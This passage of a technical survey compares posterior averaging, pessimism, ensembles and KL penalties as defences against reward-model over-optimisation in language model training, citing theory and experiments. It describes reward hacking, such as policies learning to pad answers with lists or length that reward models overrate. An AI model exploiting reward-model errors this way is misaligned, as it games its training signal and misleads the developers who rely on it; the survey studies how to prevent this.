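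These results are hard to interpret because the main text and appendix disagree about which treatment is rare in the uneven data. The main text describes the worse treatment as rare, but under the appendix's formula the better treatment is rare, chosen only 5% of the time in the most extreme setting. The theory predicts an advantage for pessimism when the data cover the better treatment well, so it would not explain the reported advantage if the appendix is correct.

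Zhou and colleagues also used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The treatment options were 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses, and the outcome was an organ-failure score. The pessimistic rule mostly recommended no vasopressor, as the doctors had, and it had the highest estimated reward of the three methods compared. That estimate came from reweighting the records of patients whose doctors' choices happened to match the rule, not from testing the rule on new patients.

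Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, maximise posterior expected value subject to a separate limit on risk. For each group of people with the same characteristics, they compute the posterior probability that a new decision would be worse than the existing one. The average of this probability over the population must stay below a cap ε. The expected value and the risk are both simple averages over posterior draws, so the method works with the same tree models as Logan and colleagues' rule.

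In their illustration, nobody currently receives the treatment. Its effect has posterior mean 10 and variance 100 in one group, and mean 1 and variance 0.1 in the other. The posterior rule treats everyone. The probability of harm is about 16% in the first group and 0.1% in the second, which averages 8% if the groups are equally large. A cap of 5% would therefore exclude the first group and reduce the expected gain from 5.5 to 0.5 per person. A probability of harm doesn't depend on how large the harm or the benefit would be, so capping it can greatly reduce the expected gain.

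In simulations with 50 to 500 people, however, a cap of about 0.05 raised the average outcome above that of the uncapped posterior rule, especially when the data were scarce or noisy. This is consistent with the proof that the posterior rule is best on average, because that average is over problems drawn from the prior, whereas the simulation repeated one fixed problem. That problem also favoured caution, because the treatment harmed three quarters of the people and the existing policy was to treat nobody.

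Jia and colleagues re-analysed the scoring system that rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets for American air-strike planners in 1969, though they also mention medicine as a possible use of their method. The old system always gave the same score to the same inputs, so the data had no overlap and evaluating any alternative required extrapolation. In a simulation of this setting, a prior with smoother effects led to further extrapolation and a higher risk of harm. The penalty also depends on the prior, because the prior determines the model's uncertainty about cases outside the data.

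### Does the worst case really favour pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues show that a worst-case criterion does not by itself favour pessimism. They consider rules that pick the option with the highest μ̂(a) + α/√N(a). A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For any α within the usual range, the worst-case loss is at most a constant times √(log(k/δ)/N_min), where N_min is the number of trials of the least-tried option. No rule of any kind can do much better, because the best option may be the one with the fewest trials. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) finds the same limit for systems that make only a few further decisions.

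No rule is best on every problem. If the data cover a good option well and the bad ones poorly, a pessimistic rule picks the good option, while an optimistic rule picks an untested bad one. If the data cover only bad options, a pessimistic rule picks one of those, and an optimistic rule finds something better. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule loses arbitrarily more on some problems than the rule that suits those problems.

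The same paper gives two replies in defence of pessimism, one of which concerns how often pessimism does better. If m of k options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each, the pessimistic rule has a lower loss bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is 99.6% when m is five and k is ten. The same argument favours pessimism over the greedy rule. In simulations with two options, pessimism and optimism each did better half the time. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules approached 100%.

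In the other reply, Xiao and colleagues change the criterion, dividing the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. But dividing this way gives less weight to large losses on problems where the best option has little data, which is where pessimism does worst.

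The counting argument applies fairly well to language models. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning choose from an enormous number of possible responses, but annotators mostly compare competent, ordinary ones. The data therefore cover some good responses well and most strange ones hardly at all, and pessimism has the advantage under these conditions. Pessimism would be a handicap if the annotators had seen only mediocre responses.

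A KL penalty may make a separate penalty for uncertainty less necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL-penalised objective, acting greedily on the estimated rewards matches the best guarantees that earlier work obtained with optimism or pessimism. In the offline case, the amount of data needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε. The proof relies on the optimal policy being able to raise a response's probability over the reference policy's by only a limited factor.

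That limit depends heavily on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible factor is exp(1/β). This is about 7 at β = 0.5, which keeps the policy close to familiar responses, but about 485 million at β = 0.05, which rules out almost nothing.

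## The case that neither method reaches the errors that matter

Averaging and pessimism both start from a posterior, which covers only the errors that its model allows for. Suppose every plausible reward model scores confident nonsense two points too high. The average score is then also two points too high, and because the models agree, a penalty for uncertainty subtracts almost nothing. Selecting harder for high scores makes this worse, because averaging and penalties hold back responses that only some models overrate, and the top responses are increasingly those that all the models overrate.

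### Where "just use Bayes" stops working

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish several ways in which optimising a proxy can fail. One is the optimiser's curse, which they call regressional Goodhart. Another is extremal Goodhart, where the proxy tracks true value over the ordinary range but optimisation reaches options where it no longer does.

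The proposed remedy for the optimiser's curse is to "just use Bayes". In the example given, true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading is the true value plus or minus 10 with equal probability. A reading of 10.5 almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, and a reading of −8 means 2. Someone who knows how the noise is distributed can therefore remove nearly all of it and choose the better option, despite its much lower reading.

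Demski and Garrabrant say this remedy requires a feasible calculation, which often isn't available, and a realizable prior, meaning that one of the hypotheses it covers is true. Without realizability, the posterior may never converge, and its probabilities need not match real frequencies. A good enough prior would solve extremal Goodhart too, but they doubt that anyone can supply one, because the search selects the options that look best under that prior.

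In the essay *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully solves even regressional Goodhart. A weighted average of several slightly wrong utility functions is another slightly wrong utility function, so it may also fail under enough optimisation. Even if the right function is among the hypotheses, it may need more than half the total weight to guarantee that it has any influence on the result.

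Suppose a posterior gives equal weight to five reward functions, one of which is right. Response A scores 1 under all five. Response B scores 3 under the four wrong functions and −5 under the right one, so the posterior rule picks B because its average is 1.4. Stuart Armstrong, whose earlier proposal Demski was answering, replied that true utility may fall steeply when something important is lost. If the right function gave B −20 instead, B's average would be −1.6 and the rule would reject it.

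A worst-case rule rejects B either way, so this is partly an argument for pessimism. But if the posterior doesn't include the right function, B scores 3 under every remaining hypothesis, and both rules pick it.

### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this argument into a form that people can measure. They put the scores of J reward models on a common scale and split the score that model j gives to response y into three parts:

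$$r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)$$

Here q is true quality, and b_j is an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't affect which response has the highest average score. The errors e_j do vary between responses. If each has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error in the ensemble's average score has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

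Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so if ρ is positive, the variance of the mean error never falls below ρσ². With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, that limit is 0.5. Five models give a variance of 0.6, about the same as 1.7 independent models would.

Afrin and Shihab also show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen response's average score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log N) on average, where v is the variance of the mean error and N is the number of candidates. The bound excludes the prompt offset. The table applies it to 100 candidates with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The last column gives the actual average overstatement if true quality and errors are independent and normal, and true quality has variance 1.

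| Reward models | Variance of mean error | Average disagreement | Bound on overstatement | Overstatement, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.03 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.35 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 2.20 | 1.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.15 | 1.02 |

Disagreement here is the variance of the models' scores for a single response. Each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u_j. Averaging the scores removes most of the individual part but none of the shared part. Disagreement depends only on the individual parts, because c moves every score equally. With five models, the shared part makes up 0.5 of the 0.6 error variance that remains after averaging, and a penalty based on disagreement does not reflect it.

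No method that uses only the reward models' scores can separate true quality from an error that all the models share. Adding any function h of the responses that averages zero to true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if five reward models all give long answers an extra point, the scores are the same whether long answers really are a point better or all five models overrate length by a point. A Bayesian can still divide the extra point between quality and shared error, but the prior determines that division, and more scores will not change it.

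### What the audits found

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families (three DeBERTa models, a Gemma and a Mistral). In one audit, two small language models each wrote up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts, and scores from a held-out reward model of a fourth family stood in for true quality. An ensemble of four models from all three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

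Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The chosen responses themselves improved less, with their shortfall from the best candidate falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Only a few ensembles were tried, so these changes may partly reflect which models were added. The figure of 1.5 may also be too low, because any mistake by the held-out model appears in every measured error and so looks like shared error.

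Another audit avoided that problem by using school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct. With 32 candidate answers per problem, 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer.

| Selection rule | Problems where it picked a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five scores | 13 |
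| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The average of a five-model ensemble picked a correct answer on 2.8 percentage points more of the problems than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But no rule was reliably better than the plain average, and both averaging and pessimism missed the correct answer on more than two thirds of the problems that had one. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would individual errors too large for five models to average out. The audit covered only one task and one weak language model, so it doesn't show how much shared error matters elsewhere.

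### More models from the same source

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about large ensembles. It treats the reward models as independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and averages their scores. As the number n of reward models grows, the policy that is optimal for this average under a KL penalty has a true reward that converges to that of the policy optimal for r̄, the mean of the distribution. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

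A large enough ensemble does as well as the true reward would if r̄ equals the true reward, but if the models share a bias, the ensemble converges just as reliably to the policy that is optimal for the biased reward. Repeated training runs vary the random seed but not the annotators' beliefs, so a mistake that most annotators made stays in r̄ no matter how many runs a developer does.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the KL penalty gets lighter. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant in the bound is exp(2/β)/β, which is about 109 at β = 0.5 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. The theorem does not estimate how large the shared bias is in practice, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles in their experiments.

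### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to familiar responses, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, as it does under a power law.

Their construction takes a high score t and raises the total probability of responses that score above t to 1/t. Each of those responses scores more than t, so this adds about one point or more to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their total probability rose. The table shows this divergence, in nats, for three distributions of scores under the reference policy.

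| Threshold t | Power law, P(score > t) = 1/t³ | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 5,000 |

Under the power law, a policy can gain a point of average score with almost no increase in KL divergence by giving a vastly overrated response one time in 10,000 and leaving the rest unchanged. If true quality is light-tailed, such a rare response can't noticeably raise average quality above the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They claim only that the KL penalty doesn't rule out such policies, not that training will always find them.

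The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. As the KL penalty gets lighter, true quality then rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. Both results also hold for selecting responses whose scores exceed a threshold, which resembles best-of-N.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests that, when errors follow a power law, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. This limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Best-of-500 selects roughly the top 0.2%, which would require a correlation of about 0.999998.

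Reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about that reward model, but 16,000 samples contain little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny share of possible sequences.

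If the errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal. The score is exact when quality is below −1 or above 1; in between, it includes normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of about 0.87, and one that scores 3 only about 0.45, because a score of 3 more often comes from a large error on a mediocre response.

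How errors depend on quality also matters when the errors are heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case with power-law errors in which the worst responses tend to have the largest errors. The average quality of the top-scoring responses falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the power law has a lighter tail. But if quality and errors are jointly normal, average quality keeps rising even when the two are correlated, as long as quality varies more than the errors do. A developer would therefore need to know how the errors depend on quality as well as how heavy their tail is.

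### The Bayesian reply

Most of these results are about maximising a raw score or an ensemble's average score. A supporter of posterior expected reward can reply that a posterior that allows for very large errors discounts extreme scores, as in the *AISC team report*'s examples. Suppose true quality is standard normal and the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. The expected quality of a response is then about 0.4 at a score of 10, 0.2 at 20 and 0.04 at 100.

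The reply also covers catastrophic Goodhart. In this example, posterior expected quality has an upper limit, however high the raw score, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. If developers used posterior expected quality as the reward, rare responses with extremely high raw scores would gain nothing from them. But this works only if the errors are assumed to have a heavy enough tail. In the *AISC team report*'s calculations with one family of distributions, expected quality kept rising with the score unless the errors had a heavier tail than true quality and a tail at least as heavy as an exponential's.

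A prior can also include shared error. In the earlier example of five reward models with correlation 0.5, if true quality has a variance of 1, the best average score among 100 candidates is about 3.17. If the prior includes disagreement as the only source of error, the predicted quality is 0.91 times that score, or 2.88. If it also includes the shared error, the prediction is 0.625 times the score, or 1.98, which is correct on average.

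Both priors lead to the same choice of response, though, because each shrinks every score by the same factor. A prior can change the choice only if it specifies which kinds of response have large shared errors. A developer might know, for example, that the models overrate long answers, or that nobody has checked their scores for answers in unfamiliar formats. The remaining sceptical objection is then that nobody knows enough to write down the right prior, even though Bayesian methods can represent the errors.

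### The outside data such a prior needs

To get this knowledge, the developer needs separate evidence about quality, such as checks of factual or mathematical answers, tests of code, or slow review by experts. The reward models' own scores can't supply it, and neither can more comparisons from the same annotators. The checked responses also have to include the kind that strong optimisation produces, since ordinary responses tell the developer little about errors at the extremes.

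In the discussion of *Does Bayes beat Goodhart*, Demski describes a learner that uses such evidence. If options scored above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, the learner lowers their scores, and an option scored at 0.989 may then rank highest. Over time, the learner corrects any overestimate it observes often. Rare extremes remain a problem because the learner can correct them only after encountering them repeatedly.

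A single outside measure isn't enough to estimate the size of the shared error, because the measure's own noise looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that two measures are enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. In a simulation where the mean error's true variance was 0.625, one noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

Independent measures are hard to find for the open-ended prompts that most need a reward model. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer who used these models to correct an ensemble would get different corrections from each.

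The amount of data also matters. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on selection error for the mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of responses. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so none of the 855 certificates they computed was informative. They estimated that an informative certificate would need roughly 100,000 pairs. A developer who only wants to estimate the average overstatement among top-scoring responses needs far less data. If the errors of those responses have a standard deviation of 1, checking 400 of them gives a standard error of 0.05. The estimate would apply only to the current policy, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement after further training.

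Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, which needs no prior over the errors. The system samples at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best option. If the average size of the error under the trusted distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.02 and the top 1%, this bound is 2 points.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it can't make any response more than N times as likely as before. The expected overestimate is at most N times the average size of the error on ordinary responses, even if every reward model shares the error. With 100 drafts and an average error of 0.02, the limit is again 2 points. With 60,000 drafts it is 1,200 points, which is too high to offer any protection.

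## Whether uncertainty estimates rise where the reward model is wrong

Averaging and pessimism both protect a system only if the uncertainty is large for the responses that the reward model overrates. Several teams have tested this on language models. They used a single reward model's score as the plug-in rule, an ensemble's mean score as a rough version of the posterior rule, and the ensemble's lowest score or variance-penalised mean as the pessimistic rule. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared all three on the same responses, and Afrin and Shihab later did the same with mathematics problems. Neither team had a true posterior over reward functions.

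### How well disagreement predicts error

An early direct measurement was discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models revealed epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited data. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy started with a different random final layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

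The ensemble's predictions of which summary people would prefer were well calibrated, but this doesn't show that its uncertainty rises where the reward model is wrong. A prediction of 50% is correct for two equally good summaries, however much data the models have. It can also result from too little data on summaries of that kind, and it is a sign of possible error only in that case.

To separate the two cases, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to label data for a new ensemble. They then knew the correct probability for every pair, so they could measure the ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even 0.36 is weak. If disagreement and error are jointly normal after rescaling, and two pairs are picked at random, the pair with more disagreement has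 the larger error about 62% of the time.

They found the same weakness when they used disagreement to decide which 4,096 comparisons to label. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons picked at random. Extrapolating from their results, they suggest that an ensemble of thousands of models might give good enough estimates.

These were ordinary summaries, though, and over-optimisation involves responses that an optimiser has selected for high scores. Disagreement does grow under optimisation. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the mean of five reward models, the variance among the five rose almost threefold, but it rose much less when they penalised it. So disagreement gives some warning of over-optimisation, but the warning is useful only if acting on it produces better answers.

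### Averaging compared with pessimism

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters were trained on the labels. They ran the experiments with the labels intact and with a random quarter of them reversed, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. For best-of-N, they drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

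With intact labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, every ensemble rule ended with a gold score about 30% above the average for single reward models, and none over-optimised. With reversed labels, the gain was about 75%, but the gold score under the mean rule peaked and then declined as N grew. It did not decline under the pessimistic rules.

That decline did little harm. At N = 12,500, the mean rule's choices had a higher gold score than a single model's choices on 57.8% of prompts. The figure was 58.3% for the lowest-score rule and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The next table gives this win rate for other proxy sizes and for reinforcement learning, all with a quarter of the labels reversed.

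| Method | Proxy parameters | Mean of five | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N, averaging provides most of the improvement. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest proxies averaging does hardly better than a single model. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning moves the policy further from the original. Best-of-12,500 moves it only about 8.4 nats, whereas the team's plots for reinforcement learning extend to 150 on a slightly different measure.

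In reinforcement learning, pessimism ended over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. The exact weight on the variance mattered little. Coste and colleagues used 0.5, whereas Hahami and colleagues' effective-reward formula would give 50 for a KL coefficient of 0.01.

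The label errors in these experiments may have been unusually easy to handle. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any kind of response, so their effects tend to cancel out as data accumulate, unlike the effects of a mistake that most annotators make.

### Mistakes that every reward model makes

Results with real human preferences were less favourable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, began with Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too alike because they start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task and size.

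All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Ordinary validation therefore did not reveal large differences in how the models scored the best candidates.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared best-of-N answers with the original policy's answers on a Reddit summarisation task. With their 3-billion-parameter reward models, they found the following win rates.

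| Reward used for selection | Win rate over original policy |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. Pessimism added little. Using the ensemble's mean score was usually the best or nearly the best rule, and more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on this task. The lowest-score rule was generally worse than the alternatives. That rule needs the models' scores to share a reference point, so the team trained the reward models to keep their scores centred near zero.

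Reinforcement learning exposed mistakes that the ensemble did not correct. In the preference data for a general assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After the assistant was trained against the mean of five reward models from different pretraining runs, about half of its responses contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Policies trained against individual members mostly changed in the same ways.

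A variance penalty can miss such a mistake. Suppose five reward models have learned from short summaries that each extra hundred words is worth 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points. They give a summary with 300 extra words a bonus of between 2.7 and 3.3 points, even though no annotator saw one that long. The variance of the five bonuses is 0.045, so a penalty of half the variance removes about 0.02 points from an average bonus of 3. Disagreement grows with length, but the bonus also grows and remains far larger.

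This matches Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the result as an instance of their theorem that a large ensemble converges to whatever bias its members share.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring layers on top of one shared network reached a gold reward similar to three separate reward models. Both did better than a single model. If sharing almost the whole network makes so little difference to the gold reward, separately fine-tuned reward models may not be very diverse.

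### A posterior centred on the plug-in score

An ensemble only crudely approximates a posterior. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, approximated the posterior more directly for a reward model with 70 million parameters. They used the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable parameter values and measures how sharply the posterior falls away from them in each direction. It then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. To keep the calculation manageable, they applied the method only to a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

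Near the most probable values θ_MAP, they treat the score as a linear function of those weights:

$$r_\theta(x, y) \approx r_{\text{MAP}}(x, y) + g(x, y)^\top (\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

Here g measures how much the score changes with each weight. The posterior is centred on θ_MAP, so the second term averages to zero and the posterior mean of the score equals r_MAP, the score from the ordinary reward model. The variance of the score is gᵀΣg, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. This variance is large for responses whose scores depend on weights that the data constrain only loosely.

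By construction, the posterior rule and the plug-in rule always pick the same response, so if the single reward model does better when the variance is also used, the whole gain comes from the penalty.

Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used a gold model with 7 billion parameters. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward gave considerably better results, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked about as well. A plain ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further.

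This is good evidence that a penalty can help where posterior averaging, as approximated here, changes nothing. A supporter of posterior expected reward could again attribute the result to the prior. Yang and colleagues used a generic normal prior on the added weights, which does not encode the belief that very high scores for strange responses are usually errors.

The ensemble version of the penalty also makes the doubtful assumption that the members' errors are independent. If five members each have variance 1, it gives their average a variance of 0.2. In Afrin and Shihab's model, with a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, the correct figure would be 0.6. Tuning the size of the penalty can make up for this if the variance is understated equally for every response, but not if some kinds of response have more shared error than others. The formula also leaves out how much the members'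 scores differ, which is what Coste and colleagues penalise.

### Unusual responses and uncertain scores

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, and some methods use a signal that needs less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalises responses that produce unusual internal features in a single reward model. These features are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a response. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the features of typical responses. A large prediction error on a new response suggests that it is unlike the training examples. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward.

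They trained the predictor on a small language model's own answers to GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. They then tested best-of-N with up to 512 answers per problem on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on the varied, difficult reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
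|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty reduces over-optimisation. On GSM8K, accuracy falls nearly 8 points from its peak with the reward model alone, and 1.5 points with the penalty added. But the penalty also works well without the reward model. At N = 512 on GSM8K, the penalty alone scores 8.8 points higher than the reward model alone, and the two combined score 9.6 points higher. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model to the penalty makes the results worse.

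The penalty selects good responses even when used alone, which an estimate of reward uncertainty should not do. A response that is certainly bad has low posterior variance, so choosing the response with the lowest variance is not a sound way to find a good one. The penalty works alone because it measures how typical a response is, and a competent model's typical answers are often right. The predictor is trained without preference labels or data on whether answers were correct, so it has no information about which of the reward model's scores are accurate.

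Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts required each response to end with the final answer in a fixed format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 for a word problem was long, wrong and not in that format, and it ranked 996th on the combined score. Random guessing would score far above 1.7% on BigBench-Hard because many of its tasks are multiple-choice, so many of the failures there are probably answers the grader could not parse.

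Typicality is a good substitute for reward uncertainty only if the reward model errs mostly on unusual responses. Yu and colleagues assume this when they prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N. In their simplified setting, true quality depends only on a small set of familiar features, and the reward model is exactly right about those. In practice, the method would give little or no penalty to a fluent answer in the usual style with a subtle mistake, and would heavily penalise an unusually good answer in an unfamiliar style.

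Predictors that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately made worse penalties. They gave final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2% on GSM8K, while less accurate, lightweight predictors gave between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think the more accurate predictors also predicted the features of unusual responses well, and so failed to flag them. Predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, a standard way of detecting novelty, worked much less well, reaching 74.9% at best. The reward model's own features therefore help to identify bad choices. The published comparisons don't include an ensemble, so we can't tell from them whether typicality works better than disagreement.

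### Closeness to a reference policy

Typicality and disagreement may even give opposite signals. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy. This method learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses a coefficient β to keep the policy close to a reference policy. They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three reward models as the reward, and checked whether its answers were correct.

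The versions with higher β had been held closer to the reference, and their responses were nearer to the reward models' training data. Yet the average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09 for these versions. Sahoo and colleagues also report that over-optimisation got worse. Their measure of damage, which adds up how far the learned reward exceeded accuracy, each relative to its starting value, rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and 145.8. They conclude that conservative training can make later exploitation worse.

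The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study tests only three values of β, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure of damage also looks unstable. For the lowest β, the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy reached about minus three million at one point. That probably means starting accuracy was zero, so the formula divided later accuracy by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The three damage figures would then be on different scales.

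Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation also has problems. They argue that a high β narrows the range of responses the policy gives, which makes it more vulnerable to the reward models' errors. But the policy's entropy, their measure of that range, was almost identical in all three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that entropy rises with β.

If the result holds up, it would be a reason not to assume that a policy producing familiar responses is safe to optimise further. It would not count against penalising uncertain rewards, because the conservatism it concerns is closeness to a reference policy during earlier training. The later stage used the plain ensemble mean, with no penalty for disagreement among its members.

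### Fewer bad runs at the same average

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use the variance to adjust the KL penalty instead of the score. Their objective makes it more expensive to raise the probability of a response whose reward is uncertain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat R(x, y) - \beta\, \sigma^2(x, y) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

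Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x, y) - c(x)}{\beta\, \sigma^2(x, y)} - 1\right)$$

The constant c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The paper's formula omits it, which is correct only if every response to a prompt has the same variance. A response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy only if its estimated reward minus βσ² is greater than c(x). The method therefore applies a form of pessimism, since a response with higher variance needs a higher estimated reward to become more likely.

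In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with the ordinary objective and 80 times with their variance-aware one. Ten scoring layers on one frozen network supplied the reward and its variance, and a larger reward model provided the gold reward. The average gold reward was 0.31 for the ordinary runs and 0.34 for the variance-aware runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 29% of the ordinary runs ended with a lower gold reward than the original policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware runs.

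This fits the theory, since pessimism's guarantees concern bad cases rather than the average. A developer who will train and release one model could benefit a lot if the chance of making it worse falls from 29% to 5%.

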